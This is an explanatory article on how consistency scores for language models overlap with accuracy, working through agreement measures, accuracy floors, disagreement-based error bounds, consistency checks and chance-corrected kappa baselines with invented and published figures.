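# How to separate consistency from accuracy when measuring language models

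## Why accurate models score as consistent

The consistency of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is how well its answers agree when people repeat a question or reword it. This matters to users because two people who ask the same question in their own words expect the same answer. Researchers often report consistency beside accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, but the two measures are not independent.

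Consistency and accuracy are only partly separate. A model that answers every question correctly, whatever the wording, also gives the same answer to every rewording, so its perfect consistency score adds nothing to its perfect accuracy score. Real models make mistakes, but the overlap shrinks only gradually as accuracy falls, and comparing a weak model with a strong one can count the same difference in accuracy twice. The practical problem is to measure how much of a consistency score remains after accounting for accuracy.

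### Three things that go by the name of consistency

A consistency test needs at least two versions of each question. These versions, called variants, can be rewordings, reorderings, translations or logically related questions. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, used paraphrases. They gave models of the BERT generation, which fill in a blank in a sentence, pairs such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...". A model that fills in NBC the first time and ABC the second is inconsistent. When one variant negates the other, the consistent answers are opposites, so a model that marks both "Rabat is the capital of Morocco" and "Rabat is not the capital of Morocco" as true has contradicted itself. In a repeated run, the question stays the same. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards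 a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times.

Raw consistency is the share of question pairs on which the answers fit together, with no correction for accuracy or chance. This definition doesn't specify what "fit together" means, and published work uses "consistency" for quantities whose values can differ widely.

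Answer agreement is the share of pairs in which both responses give the same answer, right or wrong. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers Marrakesh in English and Marrakesch in German when the right answer is Rabat, which makes the model perfectly consistent even though both answers are wrong.

Correctness agreement is the share of pairs in which both responses are right or both are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. If the model had said Marrakesh once and Casablanca once, the pair would have counted as agreement because both answers are wrong. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define consistency as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong. Their problems have only two possible answers,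 so any two wrong answers to a problem are the same. With four options or free text, wrong answers can differ. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured consistency on mathematics problems both by correctness and by the number the model gave. Stronger models looked more consistent when scored by correctness, but the numbers they gave still varied.

Some researchers also report the share of questions on which every variant comes out right. This is really an accuracy score with a harder pass mark, and Elazar and colleagues sensibly gave it a column of its own. Their figures for the larger BERT model show how much the choice matters:

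- it answered 48.1% of questions correctly in the standard wording;
- it gave the same answer on 61.1% of paraphrase pairs;
- it was right on every paraphrase for only 29.5% of questions.

All three numbers describe one model on one set of facts, and a headline could call any of the last two its consistency.

The all-variants score can also fall sharply for a model that looks nearly perfect. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, in the original wording, but only 70.0% in all wordings. Part of this drop may come from faulty paraphrases and not from the model, because each problem had about eight paraphrases and one faulty paraphrase can be enough to make the model fail the problem. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check of equivalence on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they saw. A stricter filter raised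 their agreement to about 97.7%, and a substantial gap between best-case and worst-case scores remained, so faulty paraphrases probably do not explain most of the gap.

### Two models with known counts

To see how accuracy affects consistency scores, suppose a small model and a large model each answer 1,000 four-option questions, with every question asked in two wordings.

| | Small model | Large model |
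|---|---|---|
| Right on both wordings | 400 | 850 |
| Right on the first wording only | 100 | 50 |
| Right on the second wording only | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong on both, same wrong answer | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong on both, different wrong answers | 200 | 30 |
| Accuracy (on each wording) | 50% | 90% |
| Answer agreement | 60% | 87% |
| Correctness agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Right on every variant | 40% | 85% |

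The large model leads on every line of the lower half, by 27 points on answer agreement, 10 on correctness agreement and 45 on the share of questions answered correctly in both wordings. Because these gaps differ so much, calling the large model "more consistent" without naming the measure leaves out most of the information.

Where each question has a single correct answer, two responses can match in only two ways. Either both are right, or both are wrong with the same wrong answer. So

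answer agreement = share both right + share with the same wrong answer.

The small model's agreement is 40% + 20% = 60%, and the large model's is 85% + 2% = 87%. Correct answers make up nearly all of the large model's agreement (850 of 870 matches), but only two thirds of the small model's. The small model has ten times as many repeated wrong answers as the large one, but that comparison also needs care because the small model has more wrong answers to repeat.

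The formula doesn't hold when a question has several correct answers, because a model can give two different answers and be right both times. For example, when asked which country borders Greece, a model could correctly answer Albania one time and Bulgaria the next. Elazar and colleagues excluded relations like this from their consistency measure for this reason.

The same arithmetic applies to published figures. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 who won medals in Olympic downhill skiing. Its accuracy was below 38% in every version of the task, yet its answers to the original and the paraphrased English questions matched 61.5% of the time. Correct answers can account for at most 38 of those percentage points, so the model must have named the same wrong skier twice on at least 23.5% of the questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which compares different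 models, splits the agreement expected by chance the same way, into cases where both models are correct and cases where both choose the same wrong option. It uses this split to compute a form of kappa, a score that corrects agreement for chance.

### The floor that accuracy sets

High enough accuracy guarantees some agreement. The large model gets 100 questions wrong in each wording. Even if those errors fall on 200 different questions, which is the most they can cover, the model gets at least 800 questions right in both wordings.

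In general, write p₁ and p₂ for the accuracies on the two wordings. The error rates are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, and the share of questions with at least one error cannot exceed their sum. The share of questions right on both wordings is therefore at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1,

or zero if that number is negative. Two correct answers always agree, so this is also a floor under answer agreement. For the large model it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 80%. For the small model it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, since 500 errors on each wording are enough to spoil all 1,000 questions.

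The two models' accuracies allow different ranges of scores, which changes how the raw scores of 60% and 87% compare. A model with the small model's accuracy could score anything from 0 to 100%, but one with the large model's accuracy must score at least 80%. The large model's 87% is only seven points above that minimum.

Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) derived the same bound in *When Deep Classifiers Agree* for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether separately trained image classifiers learn the same pictures first, so they needed to rule out overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Two classifiers that are each 50% accurate may have no correctly classified picture in common, because each can be right about the half that the other gets wrong. The same is true of three classifiers that are each two-thirds accurate. For any number of classifiers, the share of pictures that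 all of them get right is at least one minus the sum of their error rates, or zero if that is negative. The bound follows from counting alone, so it also holds for one model given several wordings of the same questions.

Each extra wording adds its errors to the sum, so the floor under "right on every variant" falls as the number of variants grows. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K questions and averaged 89.7% across the paraphrases. At that average, the floor is about 79% with two wordings and close to zero with about nine. GPT-4.1 could therefore in principle have been right on every variant of almost no questions, but it scored 70.0%. The floor under agreement averaged over pairs does not fall in this way, because each pair keeps its own floor of p₁ + p₂ − 1 however many pairs there are.

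Ohmer and colleagues point out that answer agreement also has a ceiling of one minus the difference between the two accuracies. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 60% in German, it gets at least 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, so agreement can be at most 80%. In the invented example, both wordings are equally hard, so the ceiling is 100% for both models.

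Ohmer and colleagues left two simple tasks, spelled-out addition and naming an element's atomic number, out of their consistency results because when a model is right every time in one version of a task, its consistency equals its accuracy in the other version and gives no further evidence of how it handles meaning. On the harder benchmarks, GPT-3.5 was still more consistent where it was more accurate. It did well at picking the more plausible cause or effect, and its consistency on that task stayed above 84%. It did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and its consistency there fell to 51.2% between English and German. Their explanation is that a model can learn the right response to each form separately, and so look consistent without connecting the forms, but is much less likely to make the same mistake in both.

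### Perfect consistency from a constant answer

A model can also score as perfectly consistent without being accurate. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of question. It was right 23.1% of the time and consistent 100% of the time, a higher consistency rate than any real model they tested.

Trained models sometimes give the same answer to every input. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) trained several language models on the MRPC dataset to judge whether two sentences mean the same. They then swapped the order of the sentences, or changed the punctuation of the labels in front of them, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. One model, ELECTRA-small, had learned to label every pair "equivalent", so its consistency was 100% under both changes. Its accuracy was 68.4%, which is just the share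 of equivalent pairs in the test data but might pass for modest competence if nobody looked at the individual answers. RoBERTa-base, with 87.0% accuracy, scored 94.9% and 97.7% on the two consistency tests. Raw consistency therefore ranked a model that ignored its input above one that had learned a good part of the task.

Today, the constant answer is often a refusal. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted the questions whose grade changed when they were reworded. The grade changed on only 4.2% of questions for LLaMA-3.1 8B, a small open model, and on 29.7% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly, while LLaMA-3.1 8B answered 0.9% correctly and declined about 96%. Declining may well be the right policy for a model that can answer so few questions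 correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model would answer consistently if it could answer more of them.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found both routes to a high consistency score in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 34 models the questions from six four-option benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. When they plotted accuracy against the share of questions on which a model never changed its answer, the points formed a U. Consistency rose with accuracy among models above about 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets, and the usual measure of size), with a correlation of 0.79, but fell as accuracy rose among smaller models, with a correlation of −0.51. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat the same answer, often a wrong one, whatever the wording.

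Four of the weakest models that Lunardi and colleagues tested may have each picked the same option number every time. The models come from three different families, yet on each of the six benchmarks their accuracies are identical to two decimal places, all between 22% and 27%. Lunardi and colleagues do not comment on the coincidence, but always picking the same option number would explain it. Each model's accuracy would then equal the share of questions whose correct answer is in that position, and its consistency would be perfect.

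Testing with negation partly guards against mistaking constant answers for consistency. A model that answers "true" to everything fails every pair made of a statement and its negation, because the two need different answers. But it passes tests that use paraphrases, translations or repeated runs, because the correct answer doesn't change within those tests.

The most accurate models give consistent answers because those answers are correct, but the least accurate can also be consistent if they give the same answer whatever the question. Neither group shows whether consistency is a trait separate from accuracy. Any evidence that it is has to come from models that are sometimes wrong and whose answers depend on the question.

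### Whether consistency is redundant

If accuracy forces so much agreement, one might conclude that consistency is not worth measuring, because sufficiently accurate models will be consistent anyway. Rabanser and colleagues consider a broader objection, to measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their capability. They concede its central point, that a model with 100% accuracy is "trivially consistent". They compare this with the observation that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, since no group can have a higher error rate when there are no errors.

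Their reply is that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Below that point, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, and the other on a different set in each run. An agent that reliably handles the same 60% of tasks is much easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on every task, because its operators can find the weak spots, repair them, or send those cases to a person. (Outcome consistency, their measure of this difference, uses each task's success rate over repeated runs.)

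The reply is right. With accuracy fixed at 90% on both wordings, the large model's agreement can still range from 80% to 100%. Agreement is 100% if the model gets the same 100 questions wrong both times, with the same wrong answers, and 80% if it fails on a different 100 questions under the second wording. Srikanth and colleagues make the same point with several problems in five wordings each, at an overall accuracy of 80%. Their consistency measure is 1 when a model gets every wording right on some problems and every wording wrong on the others. When it misses one wording in five on every problem, the formula gives 0.68.

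Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, go further and call consistency "fundamentally an independent property" of a model and its prompt, even if it may help to predict accuracy. This seems correct for the trait itself, since a model can repeat an answer without being right. But the raw consistency score still depends on accuracy, because the lowest possible score rises as accuracy does.

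The redundancy objection matters more in practice when a benchmark is close to being solved. Rabanser and colleagues argue that models are still far from perfect on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers keep building harder ones. But if a model scores 98% on each of two wordings of an easier benchmark, agreement cannot fall below 96%, and a difference of a point or two between models may be noise.

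A model with a perfect benchmark score can still be inconsistent, because a benchmark usually has one wording per question and the model may fail on others. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode solved 100% of a sample of competition mathematics problems as originally written, but 94.2% in every wording. The sample had at most 152 problems, so the difference is eight or nine problems, and the model may have missed a few of those because a paraphrase changed the problem.

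## Decide whether accuracy should be removed at all

Whether the overlap between consistency and accuracy is a problem depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone who runs a model on questions without an answer key, and wants to know which answers to distrust, should leave the overlap in. If each question has one correct answer, a model that gives two different answers to the same question must be wrong at least once, so correcting for accuracy would remove the signal this person needs. An airline that wants two customers with the same refund request to get the same decision also needs the uncorrected score, because inconsistent decisions harm its customers whatever the cause.

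A claim that one model is more coherent than another, or that coherence grows with scale, needs evidence of more than a lower error rate. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, interpret the correlation between accuracy and consistency among their larger models as a sign that models become more robust to rewording as they grow. They may be right, but rising accuracy could produce the same correlation by itself.

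### How much error a disagreement proves

For the person without an answer key, disagreement gives a guaranteed minimum error rate. Suppose each question has one correct answer and a model answers it in two wordings. If the answers differ, at most one is right, so every disagreement contains at least one error. Write d for the share of questions on which the answers differ, and e₁ and e₂ for the error rates on the two wordings. Then

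e₁ + e₂ ≥ d, so the mean error rate is at least d/2.

This is the floor under agreement, p₁ + p₂ − 1, read backwards: a lack of agreement limits how high accuracy can be.

The small model in the invented example gives different answers on 400 of its 1,000 questions, so its mean error rate is at least 20%. The large model does so on 130, which makes its error rate at least 6.5%. The true rates are 50% and 10%. The bound falls short because it counts one error where the model gave two different wrong answers, and none where it repeated the same wrong answer. Adding these back gives the exact figure:

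mean error = d/2 + ½ × (share wrong with different answers) + (share wrong with the same answer).

For the small model this is 20% + 10% + 20% = 50%, and for the large model 6.5% + 1.5% + 2% = 10%. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) uses a closely related identity for pairs of classifiers. It splits half their disagreement rate into cases where only one is right and cases where they give different wrong answers.

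More wordings make the bound sharper. If a model answers one question in five wordings with A, A, B, B and C, at most two of those answers can be right, so at least three of the five (60%) are wrong. Averaging over pairs gives a weaker bound here, because eight of the ten pairs disagree and half of 80% is 40%. With several wordings, it is therefore better to calculate the share of answers to each question that differ from the most common one, then average those shares across questions.

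Consistency doesn't set an upper bound on the error rate. The small model's 600 matching pairs could all be right or all be wrong, and we can't tell which without an answer key, so its error rate could be anything from 20% to 100%. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) makes this point about models that grade other models. Two judges who disagree cannot both be perfect, but two who agree might be perfect or might share a mistake. He compares this to error-correcting codes, which detect only some errors.

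How graders disagree can sometimes prove more than how often they disagree. In Corrada-Emmanuel's worked example, GPT-4 and a panel of people each graded 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for one side, a win for the other, or a tie. GPT-4 graded ten pairs as ties, and the panel graded three as ties. He checked every possible mix of grades in the unknown answer key to see whether both graders could be more than 50% correct on each kind of grade. No mix made this possible, so at least one grader fell short of that standard, although the method cannot identify which.

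The same reasoning applies to human labels. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) cites an agreement rate of about 80% among the human experts behind MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. It argues that anyone who builds an answer key from disagreeing experts should also report what the disagreement implies about the experts' competence. If every comparison has one correct grade, a 20% disagreement rate means the experts are wrong at least 10% of the time on average.

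All of this assumes that the variants share one correct answer. A faulty paraphrase can produce a disagreement in which both answers are right, so the share of faulty pairs must be subtracted from d before halving. A manual check can put an upper limit on that share. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual check of 50 machine-written groups of related questions for each type, which found no faulty ones. If the true share of faulty groups were p, the chance of finding none in 50 would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.82%. With 95% confidence, then, at most 5.82% of the groups of each type are faulty. If the same check were the only evidence that the large model's rewordings were sound, the proven error rate would drop from 6.5% to (13 − 5.82)/2, or about 3.6%. That is a large reduction because the model rarely disagrees with itself,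 so better models need more carefully checked variants.

### Checks on answers that nobody can grade

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this logic to build a general method for finding mistakes in models that are better than any available human judge. A person who doesn't know the right answer to any single question may still know how the answers to several questions must relate. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

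*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* finds its clearest case in chess, where programs have long been stronger than people. It tests Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning, yet on 200,000 such positions the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When the two players' set-ups were swapped on 400,000 positions from a database of games, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. Where the rules allow only one move, playing it should leave the rating unchanged, but the rating moved by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases. Letting the program search eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary search for positions with inconsistent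 ratings found up to nine times as many of the large failures as random sampling did.

Forecasts are also hard to grade, in their case because the outcome isn't known yet. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for probabilities and quantities, and scored each violation of a rule from 0 to 1. The percentages below are the shares of violations that scored above 0.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
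|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Asking a question four times in the same words produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as paraphrasing it, so randomness explains only a small part of these results.

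The disagreement bound also applies to probabilities, and it can be computed before the outcomes are known. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its negation, the two forecasts must differ from the correct probabilities by a total of at least |a + b − 1|, so their average error is at least half of that. The mean violation of the negation rule was 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4, so their forecasts were off by an average of at least 0.17 and 0.05, respectively.

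The legal tests compared decisions that should fall in a certain order. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects taken from real records, and to copies of those suspects with better or worse criminal histories. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a copy with a worse history. In a separate test, a smaller model judged whether cases showed human rights violations. When Fluri and colleagues paraphrased the fact that mattered most to this model, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped.

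Correcting these results for accuracy would defeat their purpose, which is to find mistakes. Leela's contradictions are mistakes even if every equally strong program makes as many. But the same numbers are weak evidence that GPT-4 is more coherent than GPT-3.5-turbo in a way that is separate from accuracy, since forecasts closer to the correct probabilities also break fewer rules. Fluri and colleagues also warn that a model can pass such checks and still have bugs.

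*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested how well 21 small models that return probabilities over fixed answers follow 50 rules of probability and choice. Their coherence scores ran from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. A reference program that ignored the input and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4, higher than any of the models, with an accuracy of 39.8%.

Training or prompting a model to pass the checks can also make its consistency an unreliable guide to its accuracy. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Yuan and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search still broke the rules, and compared several ways to repair them. One baseline, a language model with no extra training for the task, removed every violation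 but made the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, about 4% worse. Their own method, which trained a model on the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers, improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut violations by 82% to 90%. Repairing forecasts can make them more or less accurate, and you can't tell which from the number of violations that remain.

### Errors that survive every rewording

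Many systems treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right, which is more than the bound allows. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many wrong answers this lets through. They drew 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three are multiple choice: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam and an exam for market technicians. The fourth, FinQA, asks for free-form answers calculated from financial tables.

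Each question came with up to ten kinds of variant, three of each kind. Some changed only the surface by reordering or relabelling the options, rewording the wrong options, paraphrasing the question or translating it. Others added true context or irrelevant text, swapped symmetric conditions, negated the question, or repeated it with a different prompt for the reasoning. One model wrote the variants, another checked them, and GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 answered. Each of the 23,170 observations covered one question and one kind of variant under one of six combinations of models. Each observation got a consistency score from 0 (all answers different) to 1 (all the same), and Zhang and colleagues counted 0.8 or more as high.

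| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Their headline result is that 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014) have high consistency. Since 89.7% of all observations have high consistency, consistent answers are less likely to be wrong than answers overall. A filter that kept 89.7% of the answers at random would keep 89.7% of the errors on average, but keeping only the high-consistency answers keeps 60%. This lowers the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a cut of about a third, which Zhang and colleagues also report. However, two thirds of the rejected answers were correct.

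More generally, filtering multiplies the error rate by the share of errors kept divided by the share of answers kept. We can apply the same calculation to the invented models, using a filter that keeps only the questions that get the same answer under both wordings.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides two more cases. Students in a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 family models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The filter here keeps a question if at least 80% of its answers match.

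| | Answers kept | Errors kept | Error rate before | Error rate after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (invented) | 60% | 40% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Large model (invented) | 87% | 20% | 10% | 2.3% | 77% |
| Financial questions, Zhang and colleagues | 90% | 60% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1, Ding | 77% | 71% | 52% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, Ding | 59% | 39% | 42% | 28% | 33% |

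The filter keeps a larger share of errors in the financial data than for the invented small model, but cuts the error rate by a third in both cases. On the science questions, it barely lowers GPT-4.1's error rate, and 48% of the answers that pass are wrong. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions but no more accurate, so its higher consistency was not a reason to trust it more.

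Zhang and colleagues argue that the errors left after filtering are stable and hard to remove, but part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that 77.7% of the high-consistency errors (942 of 1,213) had the same wrong answer in every variant. But the three multiple-choice sets contributed exactly 942 of these errors (248, 317 and 377), and FinQA, which has free-form answers, contributed the other 271. Most likely, every multiple-choice error counted as identical and no free-form error did, perhaps because free-form answers rarely match character for character. The 77.7% would then reflect the mix of question formats, not how stable the errors were.

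Their finding that the threshold hardly matters has a similar explanation. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the share of observations that were consistent but wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%. The model answers the original question and three variants, and if one of the four answers differs, the score falls to 0.59. A multiple-choice question can therefore score 0.8 only if all four answers agree, so raising the threshold above 0.8 changes nothing. A stricter test would need more variants, which might expose some of the remaining errors.

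More repetition doesn't expose every error, though. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drew 15 extra answers for every question that a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow. When all the errors were self-consistent, a detector based on how much the samples varied in meaning ranked errors no better than guessing. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the samples for a self-consistent error all have the same meaning.

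A second model can catch some of the errors that repetition misses. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary, because one measures variation within a model and the other measures disagreement between models. How much the second model adds depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues found more overlap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both were consistent but wrong on 159 questions, while unrelated errors would have produced about 45 shared mistakes of any kind. Some of that excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

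### Finding the accuracy to remove

Someone who wants to compare coherence needs to adjust for accuracy, but most adjustments require an answer key, and many people measure consistency because they don't have one. *FormInv* (2026), a test of mathematical reasoning under rewording, needs a key because it counts changed answers only among questions that the model got right in the original wording. This removes much of the advantage that a more accurate model has.

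One option is to label a small random sample. The same labels can be used for every model in the comparison, but the estimates are rough. With 100 labelled questions, the large model's accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The floor under agreement changes by two points for each point of accuracy, so its margin is about 12 points, and the large model's observed agreement is only 7 points above its floor. A hundred labels would be too few to judge how much of this model's agreement goes beyond what its accuracy forces. Quadrupling the labels would roughly halve both margins.

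A small labeled sample is more informative when checking an error filter, because every label can go to an answer that passed. Zhang and colleagues recommend this check before relying on a filter in a new field, and they want the error rate among accepted answers published beside the consistency score. If 100 randomly chosen accepted answers are all correct, the calculation that gave 5.82% for 50 items puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, which agreement between answers can't establish.

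A baseline computed from how often a model gives each answer requires no labels, but it corrects for the model's preference for certain answers, not for its accuracy.

The remaining option is a proxy task with known answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used one for forecasting. It measured how badly forecasters broke ten rules of probability on questions whose outcomes were already known, but too recent to be in the training data, and compared this with their Brier scores. On questions from prediction sites, violations of the rule for conditional probability had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be less accurate. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles. A correlation found on one proxy may therefore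 not carry over to another set of questions, let alone to forecasts for the distant future. The paper also acknowledges that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and a comparison of coherence has to remove that overlap.

Feng made his own proxy by choosing the facts first and having a model write a text around them, so the correct answers followed from the facts by rule. The labels are imperfect. In a spot check, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them on 41 of 48 questions, and a manual review attributed the other seven to ambiguous wording. But they are good enough to show that accuracy doesn't account for all the differences in coherence. OneJev-4B answered 89.2% of the questions correctly and scored 72.5 for coherence, while Open-Jev-9B answered 88.4% correctly and scored 83.9.

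## Choose a chance baseline

Anyone with an answer key can correct a consistency score for accuracy by working out how often two unrelated sets of answers would agree anyway, and counting only the agreement beyond that. The usual formula is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for people who sort the same cases into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

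Kappa divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when agreement is at the chance level, and negative when agreement is below that level.

The formula doesn't define chance agreement, so whoever uses it has to decide what unrelated answers would look like. That decision determines which of the two invented models looks more consistent.

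| Unrelated responders who ... | Agreement means | Chance, small model | Chance, large model | Kappa, small model | Kappa, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guess evenly among the options | same answer | 25% | 25% | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| use each letter as often as the model does | same answer | 25% | 25% | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| are right as often as the model is | both right or both wrong | 50% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
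| are right as often as the model is, and spread their errors evenly | same answer | 33.3% | 81.3% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The second row assumes that each model uses the four letters equally often. Raw answer agreement rises from 60% for the small model to 87% for the large one. Corrected agreement also rises with the first two baselines, but it falls with the last two. A paper could report any of these rows as "chance-corrected consistency".

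### Guessing among the options

The simplest baseline is one divided by the number of answer options. Two people who guess at random agree half the time on yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time on questions with four options.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) uses this baseline to compare twelve tests of whether a model's verdict on its own work matches what it set out to produce. In one test, a model writes an example of a concept, such as the sunk cost fallacy, then judges whether the example is valid. In another, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to solve the new question. Ten tests end in a yes-or-no verdict, so their baseline is 1/2. The other two have four and five options, so their baselines are 1/4 and 1/5.

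Without a correction for chance, scores on these tests would not be comparable. A kappa of 0.40 requires 70% agreement on a yes-or-no test but only 52% on the five-option test. The average kappa across ten models was 0.89 for recognizing their own valid examples, 0.40 for "none of the above", and −0.08, slightly worse than guessing, for recognizing that they had left a gap in their own reasoning.

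The baseline assumes a guesser who favors no option, but real models may favor "yes". In all ten yes-or-no tests the consistent verdict is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score a perfect 1. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated the tendency to say "yes" from consistency.

A format baseline also doesn't adjust for accuracy. It subtracts the same 25% from both invented models' agreement rates, even though the large model's accuracy alone guarantees that its answers agree at least 80% of the time.

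### How often each answer comes up

Cohen's baseline calculates chance agreement by multiplying the shares of cases that the two raters put in each category, then summing the products over the categories. If two raters each independently say "yes" to a random 90% of questions, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them on average. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) sets out the main variants. Scott's pi averages the two raters' shares before squaring them, and Fleiss extended it to any number of raters.

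With this baseline, a model can't get a perfect score by always giving the same answer. ELECTRA-small labeled every pair of sentences "equivalent", so its raw consistency was 100%. Its chance agreement was also 100%, which makes its kappa zero divided by zero, or undefined.

Kappa doesn't help with the yes-or-no tests, though, because the consistent verdict is always "yes". A model that answers "yes" 90% of the time has an observed agreement of 90% and a chance agreement of 90%. The two are equal at any other percentage too, so kappa is zero for every model that ever answers "no". Only tests in which the consistent verdict is sometimes "no" could separate consistency from a tendency to answer "yes".

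Multiple-choice questions raise a different problem because their categories are letters, and option A in one question has nothing to do with option A in the next. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* rejects the standard kappas for this reason, since reordering the options can change the letter frequencies without changing what the model knows. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain letters, which persisted when Ali rotated the options, but it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. For a model with no such preference, the frequency baseline on four-option questions is 1/4, the same as the format baseline, so the score still depends on accuracy.

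### Errors on the same questions

The third baseline comes from a comparison between people and image classifiers. By 2020, convolutional neural networks, then the standard image classifiers, recognized objects in ordinary photographs about as accurately as people did. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) examined whether the networks also used the same strategy as people. They reasoned that two systems with the same strategy should fail equally often and on the same images, with more shared failures than their accuracies alone predict.

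If two responders have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and nothing else in common, they are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). So

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is kappa with this baseline, computed from agreement on correctness. For the small model, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 50% and observed agreement is 80%, so error consistency is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. For the large model, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% and observed agreement is 90%, so error consistency is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

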